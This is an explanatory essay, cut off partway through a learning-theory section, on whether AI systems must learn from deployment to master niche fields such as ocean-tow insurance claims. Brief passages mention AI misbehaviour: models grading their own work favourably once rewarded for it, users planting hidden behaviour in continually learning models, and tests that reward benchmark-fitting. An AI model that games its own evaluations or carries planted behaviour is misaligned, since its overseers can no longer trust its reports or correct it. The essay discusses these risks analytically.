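# Does AI need to learn from deployment to master niche professional fields?

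## What the question means and how current systems learn

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, gain almost all of their ability before anyone uses them. A developer trains the model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, then fixes the weights, tests the model and releases it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) summarizes this sequence as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. The model does not learn from its conversations after release.

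Professionals study first, then learn much of the job by doing it and seeing, sometimes years later, how their decisions turned out. In *Learning on the Job* (2020), the computer scientist Bing Liu argued that AI systems also need to keep learning while in use, which the usual separation of training from testing rules out.

Whether AI systems need to learn from deployment is disputed, especially for specialised work. Deployment feedback means information about how a model's real work turned out, such as an edit a user accepted, a correction, or a lawsuit won or lost. Autonomous competence means doing a field's work to the standard of a qualified practitioner without a person checking each step. A model can fall well short of that standard and still be very useful, because a draft for an expert to review only has to save the expert time.

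Suppose a few dozen people in the world adjust insurance claims for one-off ocean tows, such as a floating dry dock going to a new owner or a retired drilling rig going to the breaker's yard. When a dock arrives with buckled plating, the adjuster has to decide whether the damage came from heavy weather, which the policy covers, or old corrosion, which it doesn't. She also decides how much to pay and whether to pursue the tug's owner for the money. A model could learn this skill in several ways.

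### What a model learns before release

In pretraining, the model adjusts its weights to predict each next piece of a very large body of text. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build systems around models, describes this as compressing statistical regularities, world knowledge and habits of reasoning into the weights. The model learns from whatever people wrote down and the developer could collect. This knowledge lasts as long as the model does, but a developer cannot easily change one piece of it without affecting the rest. For the tow adjuster's job, pretraining would probably supply the marine insurance statutes, the reported court cases and a good deal about how steel corrodes. It would not supply the insurer's unpublished settled files or the adjuster's unwritten reasons for distrusting a certain surveyor.

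Developers can extend a model's pretraining later. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a method that raises the learning rate again and mixes a small sample of the old text in with the new. Models of 405 million and 10 billion parameters learned new text this way with almost no loss on the old, though both are far smaller than today's leading commercial models. Transformer's news feature *Teaching AI to learn* overstates how much retraining an update needs when it describes one as retraining on everything the model had already learned plus the new material.

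After pretraining, developers often train the model further with reinforcement learning: they set it tasks, score its attempts and use the scores to adjust its weights. Human raters or a program may provide the scores. The tasks are often set in a training environment, an artificial workplace such as a copy of an application with a scorer attached. The model makes a batch of attempts at one task, and each attempt *i* receives a reward *rᵢ*. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of a common method, GRPO, that bases the update on *rᵢ* − *r̄*, the attempt's reward minus the batch average. The update makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If all the attempts score the same, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the batch.

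So the method needs tasks that are verifiable, meaning that a program or an agreed standard can score the result reliably, and replayable, meaning that the model can attempt them thousands of times from the same starting point. Software tasks are both. For example, a thousand copies of a model can try to add the same missing feature to identical copies of a program. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build training environments for other work, including web browsing and financial modeling in Excel.

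For tow claims, a developer could hire retired adjusters to write up two hundred old cases and grade the model's proposed settlements. Training on this work would make a lasting change to the model's weights, but it would teach the model the adjusters' idea of a good settlement. Nobody could rerun an arbitration a thousand times to find out which letter to the tug's owner would have recovered the money.

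### What a model can pick up while in use

Documents are the simplest addition. A user supplies them, or the system searches for them and adds what it finds to the model's input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Researchers at Meta introduced this method in 2020, and according to Transformer everyone now uses it. A chatbot that searches the web is one example. The tow adjuster's model could receive the policy wording, the survey report, the tug's log and the insurer's claims manual. Adding these documents doesn't change the model's weights. They remain available as long as someone keeps them on file, and an out-of-date manual is easy to replace.

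Current models often fail at tasks even when they are given documents containing the knowledge they need. For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), domain experts prepared 500 bodies of material that was invented, altered or too obscure for models to know from training, such as the legal system of a fictional country and manuals for new products, and wrote 1,899 tasks based on them. Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The one model tested without the material solved less than 1%, so the documents did contain the necessary knowledge. The average fell to 11.8% in the hardest category, which included working out laws from experimental data. An adjuster's model that had to infer the insurer's habits from forty old files would be doing something closer to that than to reading a manual. These scores are from early 2026, and newer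 models may do much better.

In-context learning means that the model changes what it does within one session in response to what it has been shown, including corrections and the results of its own attempts. Suppose the adjuster tells the model in the morning that her firm gives no weight to a corrosion report without thickness readings. The model can apply that rule to another claim that afternoon in the same session, but a new session the next week starts without it.

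The model can adapt this fast because it keeps a very detailed working record of what it reads. A later essay on Patel's blog, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, gives figures for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. The working record grows by 320 kilobytes for each token (a word or part of a word) in the session. Training leaves about 0.075 bits in the weights for each token of training text (70 billion weights of 16 bits each, divided by 15 trillion tokens), so the working record uses about 35 million times as much storage per token. This ratio compares storage, not useful information, so it exaggerates the difference in learning, but it does show why a session cannot keep growing for years. Hou and colleagues add that the model's attention is spread more thinly over long material, even when the material fits. To save room, systems often replace a long record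 with a summary. The summary can omit the reason for a hard-won decision, and the model may then undo that decision.

External memory is a store outside the model that the model can write to and search, which lets it carry information from one session to the next. *Memento-Skills* (2026) explains that a model with fixed weights has no state of its own, so anything it retains from its work must be returned to it through its input. Commercial assistants already have such stores. In *Chatbots to always-on AI*, Shivam describes OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, and Meta's Muse, both of which retain information from earlier work for later tasks.

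After a disputed claim, the tow adjuster's model might write a note that a particular surveyor had twice blamed the weather for old fatigue cracks. It could use the note on the next claim if its search found it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) lists the usual faults of large memory stores as retrieval noise, pollution by bad entries, and negative transfer, where a lesson from one kind of task harms performance on another. For example, the model might apply a rule about dry docks to drilling rigs.

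Even a crude memory can help a lot when tasks share a setting. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave a 9-billion-parameter model 109 tasks across four settings, including a single software repository and a single database. Before each new task, they showed the model its earlier attempts and their results. They call this in-context learning, but it counts as external memory here because the record outlives the task. They scored each task before the model had any feedback on it. Average success rose from 28.8% to 49.4% under the best replay policy, and to 51.6% when they also updated the weights. With replay alone, the model looked things up less often, but it also frequently skipped inspecting the current task.

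### Learning from use, live or through the next training run

The remaining route puts real work into the weights, and two quite different arrangements go by the name of learning from deployment.

In live learning, the model changes while people use it. The adjuster's supervisor corrects a draft on Monday, the correction adjusts the weights, and a slightly different model handles Tuesday's claim. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. A common precaution, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Live learning also complicates testing, because a pre-release evaluation no longer describes a model after months of updates, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out. In January 2026, the Initiative judged that the leading models were not yet learning live at scale.

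The other arrangement is ordinary retraining with better data. The developer collects logs of use, trains the next version on them, tests it and releases it. No user's model learns anything between releases. The insurer's corrections would take effect months later, mixed with those of thousands of other customers, and only if the insurer had agreed to hand over its files, which it might well refuse to do. The insurer could instead have a private set of added weights trained on its own claims, a service that Google sells for its Gemini models.

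The difference between the two shrinks as a developer retrains more often, and a model retrained every night would be close to learning live. The distinction still matters, because evidence that developers need data from real tow claims doesn't show that a model must change while it handles them. Learning from deployment also doesn't have to change the weights, because corrections and outcomes can be stored in external memory.

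### What makes a field niche

People call a field niche for at least four reasons, and each bears on deployment feedback in its own way.

A niche field may have little public text for pretraining to use. Its knowledge may exist only in how practitioners do the work, but often it is recorded in private files that the model can't access. A tow insurer, for example, could share its manual and old settlements now. Feedback from real work is hard to replace only where practitioners never wrote the knowledge down.

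A niche field may have few practitioners, so experts who can write the tasks and mark the answers for a training environment are scarce and expensive. Dou and colleagues needed about 20 hours of expert effort for each body of material and its tasks. A developer may decide that a few dozen tow adjusters don't justify the expense and effort, which would leave real use as the main source of scored examples. But a small field also produces little use to learn from. The coding tool Cursor, which uses the edits users accept to update its edit-prediction model, handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. The world's tow insurers might see a few hundred claims a year.

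Outcomes may be slow or doubtful. The adjuster settles in March, and an arbitrator decides three years later whether the tug's owner has to reimburse the insurer. A training environment cannot reproduce that signal, and deployment supplies it late and mixed with luck, since a bad settlement may never come to light if the other side gives up. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) describes training on a doubtful signal. A model of 8 billion parameters was trained on one year's annual reports at a time, from 2015 to 2020, to predict whether a company's share price would rise or fall in the 30 days after its report. Ordinary reinforcement learning made it worse on both past and future years. A method that also held the model close to its own previous version did better, and accuracy on future years rose from about 50% to about 62%. This is thin evidence, from one small model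 on one task, but it suggests that a weak signal can be usable and that much depends on how the model learns from it.

Finally, know-how may be specific to one workplace, such as which clients the firm indulges on a doubtful claim or whose signature a large payment needs. Training before release could not cover these details, because they differ from firm to firm and change when, for example, the head of claims retires. This feature makes the clearest case for learning something after release, though well-kept notes might be enough.

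These features need not occur together. A programmer who maintains a language that only one company uses has no public text to consult, but the compiler checks her work in seconds. Tow insurance has all four features, which makes it an unusually hard case.

### Four claims that sound alike

"AI needs to learn from deployment to master this field" can mean any of the following:

- Deployment feedback is necessary for the field. Without it, no amount of pretraining, task feedback and supplied documents would bring a model to autonomous competence in anyone's version of the job.
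- It is necessary for one employer's version of the job. A model could learn the general craft before release, but not how this firm practises it.
- It is necessary for reliability. A model could handle ordinary cases without it, but would make too many rare and costly mistakes to work unsupervised.
- It is only a quicker or cheaper way to a competence that developers could reach by other means.

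The claim about a whole field is the strongest and the easiest to refute. One model that handled tow claims competently and unsupervised from its first day, without feedback from earlier real claims, would refute it. The claim is much harder to confirm, because even if today's models fail at tow claims, next year's might succeed thanks to better training before release.

The claim about one employer is almost true by definition when the firm's habits are unwritten. But it may matter less than it seems, because a qualified adjuster who changes firms doesn't know the new firm's habits either, and employers often expect it to take six months or more before a new employee is worth the cost. If the standard is that of a qualified practitioner, it would be odd to require a model to have this local knowledge when it is first deployed.

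Reliability depends on how a model handles cases that test-writers did not think of. Suppose the model settles 97 of 100 claims correctly, but the other three cost the firm more than it earns on the rest. A higher average score on prepared cases is weak evidence that the model would get those three right. Showing that feedback makes the model more reliable would require counting its serious errors over long runs of real work, before and after it received the feedback.

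Most of the experiments that show a benefit from feedback support only the claim about time and cost, which does not imply that learning from deployment is necessary. *Learning on the Job* (2026), which shares its title with Liu's paper, reports lasting gains for models that kept their weights fixed and stored verdicts and corrections externally. These gains show that feedback helps, but not whether more training before release, or a better manual, would have helped as much.

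## The argument over learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel has made the best-known argument that AI must learn from its own work, and much of the case against it has also appeared on his podcast. Patel writes about office work in general, not niche fields. If his argument holds for video editors, it presumably holds for tow adjusters too. But a rebuttal that works for video editors might still fail for a trade with a few dozen members.

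### Patel's case

In December 2025 Patel described a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been looking at slides and deciding whether each dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. She thought AI would struggle with work like this. The researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel objected to the amount of work this would take. Developers would have to train the model to recognize macrophages given the way that one lab prepares its slides, then build another training pipeline for the lab's next small task.

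His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A job consists of a great many small tasks that call for judgement, and these differ between workplaces and from one day to the next.
2. Building a separate training loop for each task costs more than it saves.
3. A model with fixed weights can't learn such tasks well enough from instructions and notes.
4. So models will not do whole jobs as well as people until they can learn a job by doing it.

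Patel (2025) had supported the premise about instructions and notes with an analogy that June. A child tries the saxophone, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away, writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to the next child, who has never played either. No child will play well this way, however good the notes become. Patel thinks AI users are in that teacher's position. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that users can do far more than the teacher can. They can supply hundreds of thousands of tokens of notes, build tools, split the job between several copies of the model, and restart the same model from the same state as often as they like.

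The choice of the saxophone also helps Patel's argument, because playing it is a bodily skill that people can't pass on in writing, whereas they learn a good deal of claims work from books. The analogy fits better when the tow adjuster recognizes old corrosion in a photograph of a buckled plate, which is much like telling a macrophage from a lookalike.

In June 2026 Patel also argued, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, that the most valuable things a model could learn can be learned only in deployment: what goes on in the organisations that use it, what they use it for, and what mistakes it tends to make there. He compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who has worked through endless case studies but never done an internship. He thinks deployment is the only source of the relevant information for skills such as winning court cases or elections,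 since nobody can replay a trial thousands of times.

Patel asserts that this information is the most valuable but doesn't measure its value. A developer could get some of it without deploying the model, from an insurer's files or interviews with the insurer's staff. The model's own mistakes on real claims are much harder to obtain before release. But developers could also use those mistakes in ordinary retraining, so the argument doesn't establish a need for live learning.

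### Amodei's answer: train broadly and the model will generalise

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that Anthropic trains models on many kinds of task so that they will generalise to tasks they have never practised, rather than trying to cover every skill they might need. If this generalisation works, developers won't need to build the macrophage pipeline.

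Amodei's evidence is the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, two early language models from OpenAI, where he worked at the time. As Amodei recalls it, GPT-1 learned from about a billion words of fan fiction, and getting better at that kind of text did little to improve its performance on other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad collection of web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, and it began to generalise. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it would continue the pattern, in effect performing a rough linear regression, although it had never seen that exact problem. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is developing in the same way. Developers began with mathematics competitions, moved on to code and are now adding many other kinds of task.

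Patel replied with an argument from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. A system that learned as people do wouldn't need billions of dollars of data and purpose-built environments to learn to use Excel or a web browser, so the need for them suggests that developers are scaling the wrong thing. Amodei granted that it is a puzzle why models need trillions of tokens when people don't, but guessed that it doesn't matter. He said that people inherit a great deal from evolution while a model starts from random numbers, so pretraining has to provide some of what people get from evolution as well as some of what they learn in their lifetimes.

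The analogy with GPT-2 has a weakness that neither man raised. The web already contained text on almost every subject, so OpenAI only had to collect it. No comparable stock of training environments exists, so developers have to build them, and they build the ones they can score. GPT-2 may have coped with many kinds of text largely because its training data included many kinds. If so, its success is weak evidence that a model trained on spreadsheets and software could negotiate with a tug owner's lawyers.

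Amodei has a related doubt. He is very confident about verifiable tasks but a little uncertain about those that nobody can easily verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. Patel objected that people get better at both kinds of task, so this emphasis on verification implies that the models don't really generalise. Amodei replied that Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from verifiable tasks to the others. If he was wrong, he expected models to do all the verifiable work but only part of the rest.

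That reservation is small for office work as a whole. It matters more for the tow adjuster, because a program can check her arithmetic but not her decision to settle.

### Can a model read its way to experience?

Amodei also argues that a model can learn within a session. He describes this in-context learning as a somewhat weaker and shorter-lived version of how people learn on the job. A context of a million tokens holds as much text as a person could read in days or weeks. He thinks in-context learning and broad training together may be enough for nearly everything he expects from AI, though he said that he didn't know for sure and that Anthropic is also working on continual learning.

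Amodei points to programming, where a new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code but a model reads it at the start of a session. The model's lack of a year's experience at the company is not among the main complaints he sees about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Patel answered that programming is a special case, because the code itself is a record of what earlier workers learned, and few other jobs have such a record. Amodei took this as a concession, because if reading the code supplies everything a person would have learned on the job, a model can get that knowledge by reading. Both could be right. They roughly agree that reading can replace experience where people have written it down, but they disagree about how much of it people have written down.

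Patel also doubted the evidence from programming. He cited a 2025 study in which experienced developers, working on code they knew well, felt faster with AI tools but got about 20% less done. Amodei replied that the gains within Anthropic are unmistakable and that a company under so much commercial pressure couldn't fool itself about them. The study is old by the standards of this field, and Amodei's evidence comes from a company that sells such tools.

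They then argued about video editing, a less documented job. Patel's editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's. Amodei said that a capable enough model would watch the earlier interviews, read viewers' comments, go through the edit history, and ask Patel and his staff questions. Patel said that even on text-only tasks, such as picking the best clips from a transcript, models did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, and he couldn't help them improve as he would an employee.

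Eight months earlier he had given models five out of ten for a group of tasks that included clip-picking. He still hired people to do this work, but the two scores, though casual, suggest that models had become better at it without learning anything from him.

A tow insurer's records are probably more like Patel's than like a software company's. The settled files show what the adjuster paid, but they may not show why she believed one tug master over another. A model could ask her, and she might be able to explain. Even good records don't guarantee success, as the low scores in the tests by Dou and colleagues showed.

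Patel's remaining objection is that models perform worse as contexts get longer. Amodei called this an engineering problem and said a model may do badly at long lengths if its developer trained it at short ones. Patel later used that explanation against him in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He asked why practice on office tasks would carry over to building a business from scratch if practice on short tasks doesn't carry over to long ones. He admitted that he might be reading too much into the remark, and he probably was, because struggling with inputs longer than any seen in training is a narrower failing than being unable to apply old skills to new work.

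### Sutskever's argument from how people learn

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks current models lack the ability to generalise. In November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he asked Patel to imagine two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

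He added that companies may unintentionally design their training tasks to resemble the tests they want to do well on. A model could then score very well on tests but perform disappointingly at work, and its scores would be poor evidence of the generalisation Amodei relies on.

Sutskever had also considered the appeal to evolution three months before Amodei made it. He accepted it for sight and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for millions of years, but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent and which people still learn with much less data than models need. He inferred that people have a better way of learning. He said he had ideas about what it is but couldn't discuss them, and acknowledged that neurons might do more computation than we think, which would make it harder to copy. His argument gives a reason to think better learners are possible, but leaves open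 whether anyone is close to building one.

People lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning to make up for it, so he would build something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old" rather than a mind that already knows every job. Its makers could send this eager student off to become a programmer or a doctor, and its deployment would include a period of trial and error.

This describes one way to reach competence and doesn't rule out others. That approach also suits some fields better than others. An apprentice programmer can make mistakes on a test copy of the software, but an apprentice tow adjuster's mistakes cost the insurer money. The adjuster also sees few claims in a year, so she needs to learn a lot from each. According to The Decoder (2025), Sutskever later clarified that scaling up current methods will keep producing improvements, but that something important will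 still be missing.

Sutton takes a stronger position. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises his "big world hypothesis": the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's approximations of it need continual updating. If that is right, no set of training environments could be complete. But a human adjuster's knowledge of the world is incomplete too, and the standard here is a qualified practitioner, so a fixed model could suffice if its knowledge stayed good enough for long enough. All three men run or helped found companies that are betting on their answers.

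### Greenblatt's reply: ordinary reinforcement learning might do

Some critics accept that learning on the job matters but deny that it calls for anything new. Patel had rejected further reinforcement learning as a substitute for it in a June 2025 essay. He wrote that his editors improved by noticing small things and thinking hard about what worked, without anyone having to build a training environment for each part of their work. He could imagine a model that took a general comment and invented its own practice problems, but he thought this sounded very hard.

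The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt responded in a comment below Patel's essay. He guesses that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that the brain does something much like a reinforcement learning update. People get this feedback from colleagues or by judging the result themselves, and a developer could train a model on both kinds.

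Learning on the job would work worse for models than it does for people, Greenblatt said, because models learn less from each attempt and are worse at judging their own work, especially once training rewards them for judging it favourably. If a supervisor says that a letter to the tug's owner was too soft, the adjuster knows at once which paragraph he means. A model that receives only a low score needs many letters to work out what was wrong. Greenblatt thinks both shortcomings are matters of degree and that models and methods are improving on both.

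Patel wrote in the same essay that he knew of no public evidence that models had suddenly come to need less data. A year later he had moved somewhat closer to Greenblatt's view, and listed several training methods that might store what a model learns during a session in its weights, including one in which the model trains on practice environments it builds itself. The two now seem to disagree more about how much work remains than about whether current methods can lead to on-the-job learning.

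Greenblatt also argued that learning wasn't the main obstacle for most useful tasks. He said models were failing at software projects because they were confused or bad at long tasks. He thought simple fine-tuning (further training on a modest set of examples) with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, though nobody had packaged this as an easy product. His point about confusion was a fair description of mid-2025, but it weakens as models get better at long tasks. If models stop getting confused and employers still can't hand over whole jobs, Patel's explanation will look more plausible.

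### Specialising a model by field, country and firm

Some critics also reply that separate training loops need not be so expensive. A legal AI company could fine-tune a general model for law, then adapt it for each country, each large firm, and perhaps particular departments. Each version would build on the one before, so nobody would have to teach contract law to every firm's model. Long contexts and document search would cover the rest. These critics say that companies do little of this now because general models improve so fast that a specialised one is soon out of date. If general progress slowed, they argue, specialisation would be worth more, and AI could automate much of the fine-tuning.

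Zvi adds that Patel compares the cost of training a model with an unrealistically low cost of training a human. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and then a residency, which loses money for the hospital. A company that invested nearly that much in a model could get much more from it. The model also wouldn't have to handle every case, because it could pass unfamiliar ones to a supervisor, as junior staff do. That is a good answer for a system with a supervisor, but a model working autonomously would have to recognise unfamiliar cases reliably by itself.

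At least one company plans to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* presents Engram, whose founders want the model to know a company the way an employee of several years does. Sequoia Capital is an investment firm, and its page describes the plan but doesn't show that it works.

The argument has two difficulties in niche fields. The first is scale. Those who propose specialisation concede that it makes more sense for a major firm than for one podcaster, but reply that AI can transform the economy without automating every small role. This leaves open whether AI can master the small roles. The second difficulty is that running a specialised model can be expensive. Patel (2026) estimates in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that a model such as DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when producing more than 2,400 responses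 at once from the same weights. A single user with private weights might get less than a hundredth of that efficiency. The estimate assumes that the firm needs its own version of the whole model. Three tow adjusters would probably have to settle for a small set of added weights, as in low-rank adaptation, which would avoid much of the lost efficiency.

The other difficulty is the source of the data for the last layer. An insurer could start with its manual and old settlements. But if it retrains its version of the model every few months on drafts that its adjusters corrected, the model is learning from deployment, and the specialisation argument would show only that this learning can happen in batches.

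### Does Patel's dilemma hold?

Patel also points to AI companies' heavy spending on training environments for common office tools. He reasons that if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, this preparation is pointless, and if they won't, artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any job a person can) is not imminent. He thinks the spending suggests that the companies privately expect models to keep generalising badly.

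The first half of the argument doesn't follow. Suppose it costs *C* to teach a skill once before release and *c* for a model to learn it in one workplace, and that *N* workplaces need it. Teaching it before release is cheaper whenever *C* is less than *N* × *c*. If an environment costs $2 million and learning on the job costs $5,000 per workplace, building the environment is cheaper once more than 400 workplaces need the skill. Millions of workplaces need spreadsheet skills, so a company might build a spreadsheet environment even if its model were an excellent learner.

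Patel anticipated this objection. He agrees that it makes sense to prepare models for common tools such as browsers, but replies that people underrate how much of a job is specific to one company. The inequality supports his view when *N* is small. When *N* is 1, nobody shares the cost of the environment, and a model that could learn on the job would be much cheaper. *N* is also small for tow claims. If a dozen insurers handle them, learning on the job would cost $60,000 in total by the same invented figures, against $2 million for the environment.

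He could have added that if copies of a model can pool what they learn, as he expects, one copy could learn spreadsheets at one firm and pass the skill to all the others, and *N* would drop out of the calculation. Even then, the first customers would get a beginner, which is a reason to prepare the model anyway. Patel has since given another reason in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, where he says that reinforcement learning before release makes a model competent enough to start getting real experience. On that account, prepared skills make learning on the job possible, so they aren't pointless.

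Patel also considers, and rejects, the possibility that companies are training models on today's tasks in order to build an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how to learn efficiently. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades, and adds that nobody needs to teach a model PowerPoint in order to automate research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, disagrees with the first point. In a comment on Patel's June 2025 essay, he wrote that once AI can do the work of the best programmers, research will speed up and flexible learning will arrive much sooner. In *AI 2027*, this ability arrives gradually, through weekly and then daily rounds of fine-tuning on growing amounts of data from real work.

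The other half of the dilemma, that AGI isn't near if AI can't learn on the job, assumes that jobs require such learning, which Patel needs to prove. Amodei thinks broad training and long contexts might be enough without it. The argument also depends on the definition of AGI. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert says in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that we already have AGI and that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the path AI is on.

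*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning in the weights may be closer than most people assume. A company that thought this possible but not certain would still want a product to sell in the meantime, so we can infer little from its spending on environments about how soon it expects such learning.

### Leaving it out for safety

In the same month as his conversation with Patel, Amodei gave Ross Douthat, a columnist at *The New York Times*, a reason to avoid continual learning even if it works. He said that today's agents have fixed weights, so the same agent meets an enormous number of situations, and that this has made alignment (getting a system to act as its developers intend) easier. Agents that learned on the job would bring new alignment problems. He doubted that such learning was necessary, and suggested that leaving it out might be the way to make AI safe. He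 was sceptical of international treaties in general, but thought one that ruled out continual learning at least didn't seem certain to fail from the start.

*What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), the abstract of a keynote talk, supports the technical worry and warns that the problem goes beyond testing, because many alignment techniques also assume a single static model. Patel shares the concern and asks how a developer would stop users from planting hidden behaviour in a model that learns from all of them. But he expects continual learning to come regardless, and proposes that governments inspect companies monthly or quarterly instead of checking models before each release.

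Amodei's remark is relevant to what society should do if a fixed model can't adjust tow claims, not to whether it can. If it can't, society would have to choose between a less capable system and one that is harder to test. That choice may be less stark, because the safety argument applies mainly to live learning and much less to periodic retraining. A model with fixed weights may also change its behaviour if it can write itself notes and act on them later.

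### What each side expects to see

Patel's predictions of August 2026 mostly describe what will happen once continual learning works. They could all come true without showing that a model needs it for any particular job. The other predictions follow from the arguments above, and some come closer to testing whether a model needs continual learning.

- **Earlier releases.** Patel expects companies to release their best models sooner, because the models in use will be the ones that improve. Anthropic reportedly used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. He thinks no company could afford a gap like that once its competitors' models were learning from real work.
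- **Costly switching.** A programmer can now start a project with one company's tool and finish it with another's. Patel expects a change of model to become like replacing an experienced employee with a new intern. Good external memory could have the same effect if customers can't take their notes with them, so lock-in alone wouldn't show that the learning is in the weights.
- **Discounts for data.** Patel expects companies to subsidise customers who let them train on their sessions, and perhaps to keep the best models from those who refuse. He says coding products already make offers of this kind. Companies would want the same data for ordinary retraining.
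- **Leaders pulling away.** The model with the most users should learn the most and so attract still more users. In December 2025 Patel had expected rivals to copy any breakthrough quickly enough to prevent a runaway lead, so a large and lasting lead would fit his later view better than his earlier one.
- **Progress on unpractised tasks.** If Amodei is right, models with fixed weights will keep improving at work that nobody trained them on, including work that nobody can easily verify. Rapid gains in code and mathematics alongside little change in, say, the quality of settlement decisions would count against him.
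- **Records in place of experience.** Amodei's view also implies that a fixed model with access to six months of Patel's edits and comments could match an editor with six months in the job. It would be bad news for this view if extra records stopped helping, even in models whose developers had trained them on inputs of that length.
- **Quick learners overtaking well-prepared ones.** Sutskever's view implies that test scores will go on running ahead of usefulness, however much companies scale up current methods. A model that began a job with mediocre scores and within weeks outperformed a better-prepared rival would be striking support for him.
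- **Old methods needing less feedback.** Greenblatt's view implies that familiar reinforcement learning will work with fewer and vaguer corrections as models get better at judging their own results. If models became good judges of their work and still needed thousands of corrections to learn a supervisor's preferences, poor sample efficiency would be the larger problem.
- **More layers of specialised models.** If general models stop improving so fast, the specialisation argument predicts versions for fields, then countries, then firms. Large law firms should get theirs long before tow insurers do.

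## What learning theory says about feedback from one's own work

Learning theory studies learners roughly like Patel's graduate student without an internship. Theorists have worked out how badly a learner can do when it has only watched an expert, how badly a rule learned in one field can fail in another, and what nobody can learn from records of past decisions. These results all rest on assumptions, some of which fit tow claims much better than others.

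### How small errors compound

The simplest way to train a learner on expert work is imitation. The learner sees the situations an expert faced and what she did in each, and learns to predict her choice. Suppose it disagrees with her in only a fraction *e* of those situations, and a case involves *T* decisions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss over the case can grow with the square of *T*, faster than the roughly *e* × *T* mistakes we might expect.

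The reason is that *e* measures the learner's error rate in situations the expert encounters. A mistake may put the learner in a situation the expert never faced, where its training helps less and another mistake is more likely. In the worst case, it never recovers. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if each decision has a loss between 0 and 1, the learner's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most *T*² × *e*.

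Suppose a tow claim takes 40 decisions from first notice to final payment, and a model departs from the adjuster's choice in 0.5% of the situations she encounters. Multiplying the number of decisions by the error rate gives an expected 40 × 0.005 = 0.2 errors per claim. The upper limit is 40 × 40 × 0.005 = 8, equivalent to getting eight decisions completely wrong.

Eight mistakes is a ceiling, but in some problems mistakes do grow with the square of *T*. Ross and colleagues cite one in which the learner predicts each item in a sequence from the item before. In training the previous item is always correct, but afterwards it is the learner's own prediction. With the same *T* and *e*, the formula for that problem gives about 3.6 mistakes, which is less than half the ceiling but 18 times the simple expectation.

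Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert handles some cases, and the learner trains to copy her.
2. The learner handles cases itself, and the expert records what she would have done in each situation it reaches.
3. The learner trains again on all the examples so far, old and new.
4. The two of them repeat this for many rounds, and the developer keeps the version that does best on separate test cases.

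The training examples gradually come to include the situations that the learner's mistakes lead to. If the learner's error rate in those situations is *e*, its total loss exceeds the expert's by at most *u* × *T* × *e*, where *u* is the most that one wrong decision can add to the total loss if the expert takes over right after it. When the loss counts disagreements with the expert, *u* is 1 and the limit is 0.2.

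The contrast between 8 and 0.2 depends on two assumptions. The first is that the learner has the same 0.5% error rate in the awkward situations it creates as in the expert's orderly ones. If its error rate there is 2%, the limit is 0.8. The second is that mistakes can be repaired. If the model misses the deadline for claiming against the tug's owner, even the best adjuster can't get the money back. In the worst case *u* is as large as *T*, and the limit is 8 again. DAgger's full guarantee also includes a constant that could easily be larger than 0.2, so the figures show how the two limits grow but don't predict the results a developer would get.

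### When watching an expert is enough

These results seemed to show that watching an expert is a fundamentally worse way to learn than being corrected by one. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Foster, Block and Misra found that the gap is smaller than theorists had thought. They analysed imitation with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a learner more the less probability it gave the expert's actual choice. Developers already use this loss to pretrain language models.

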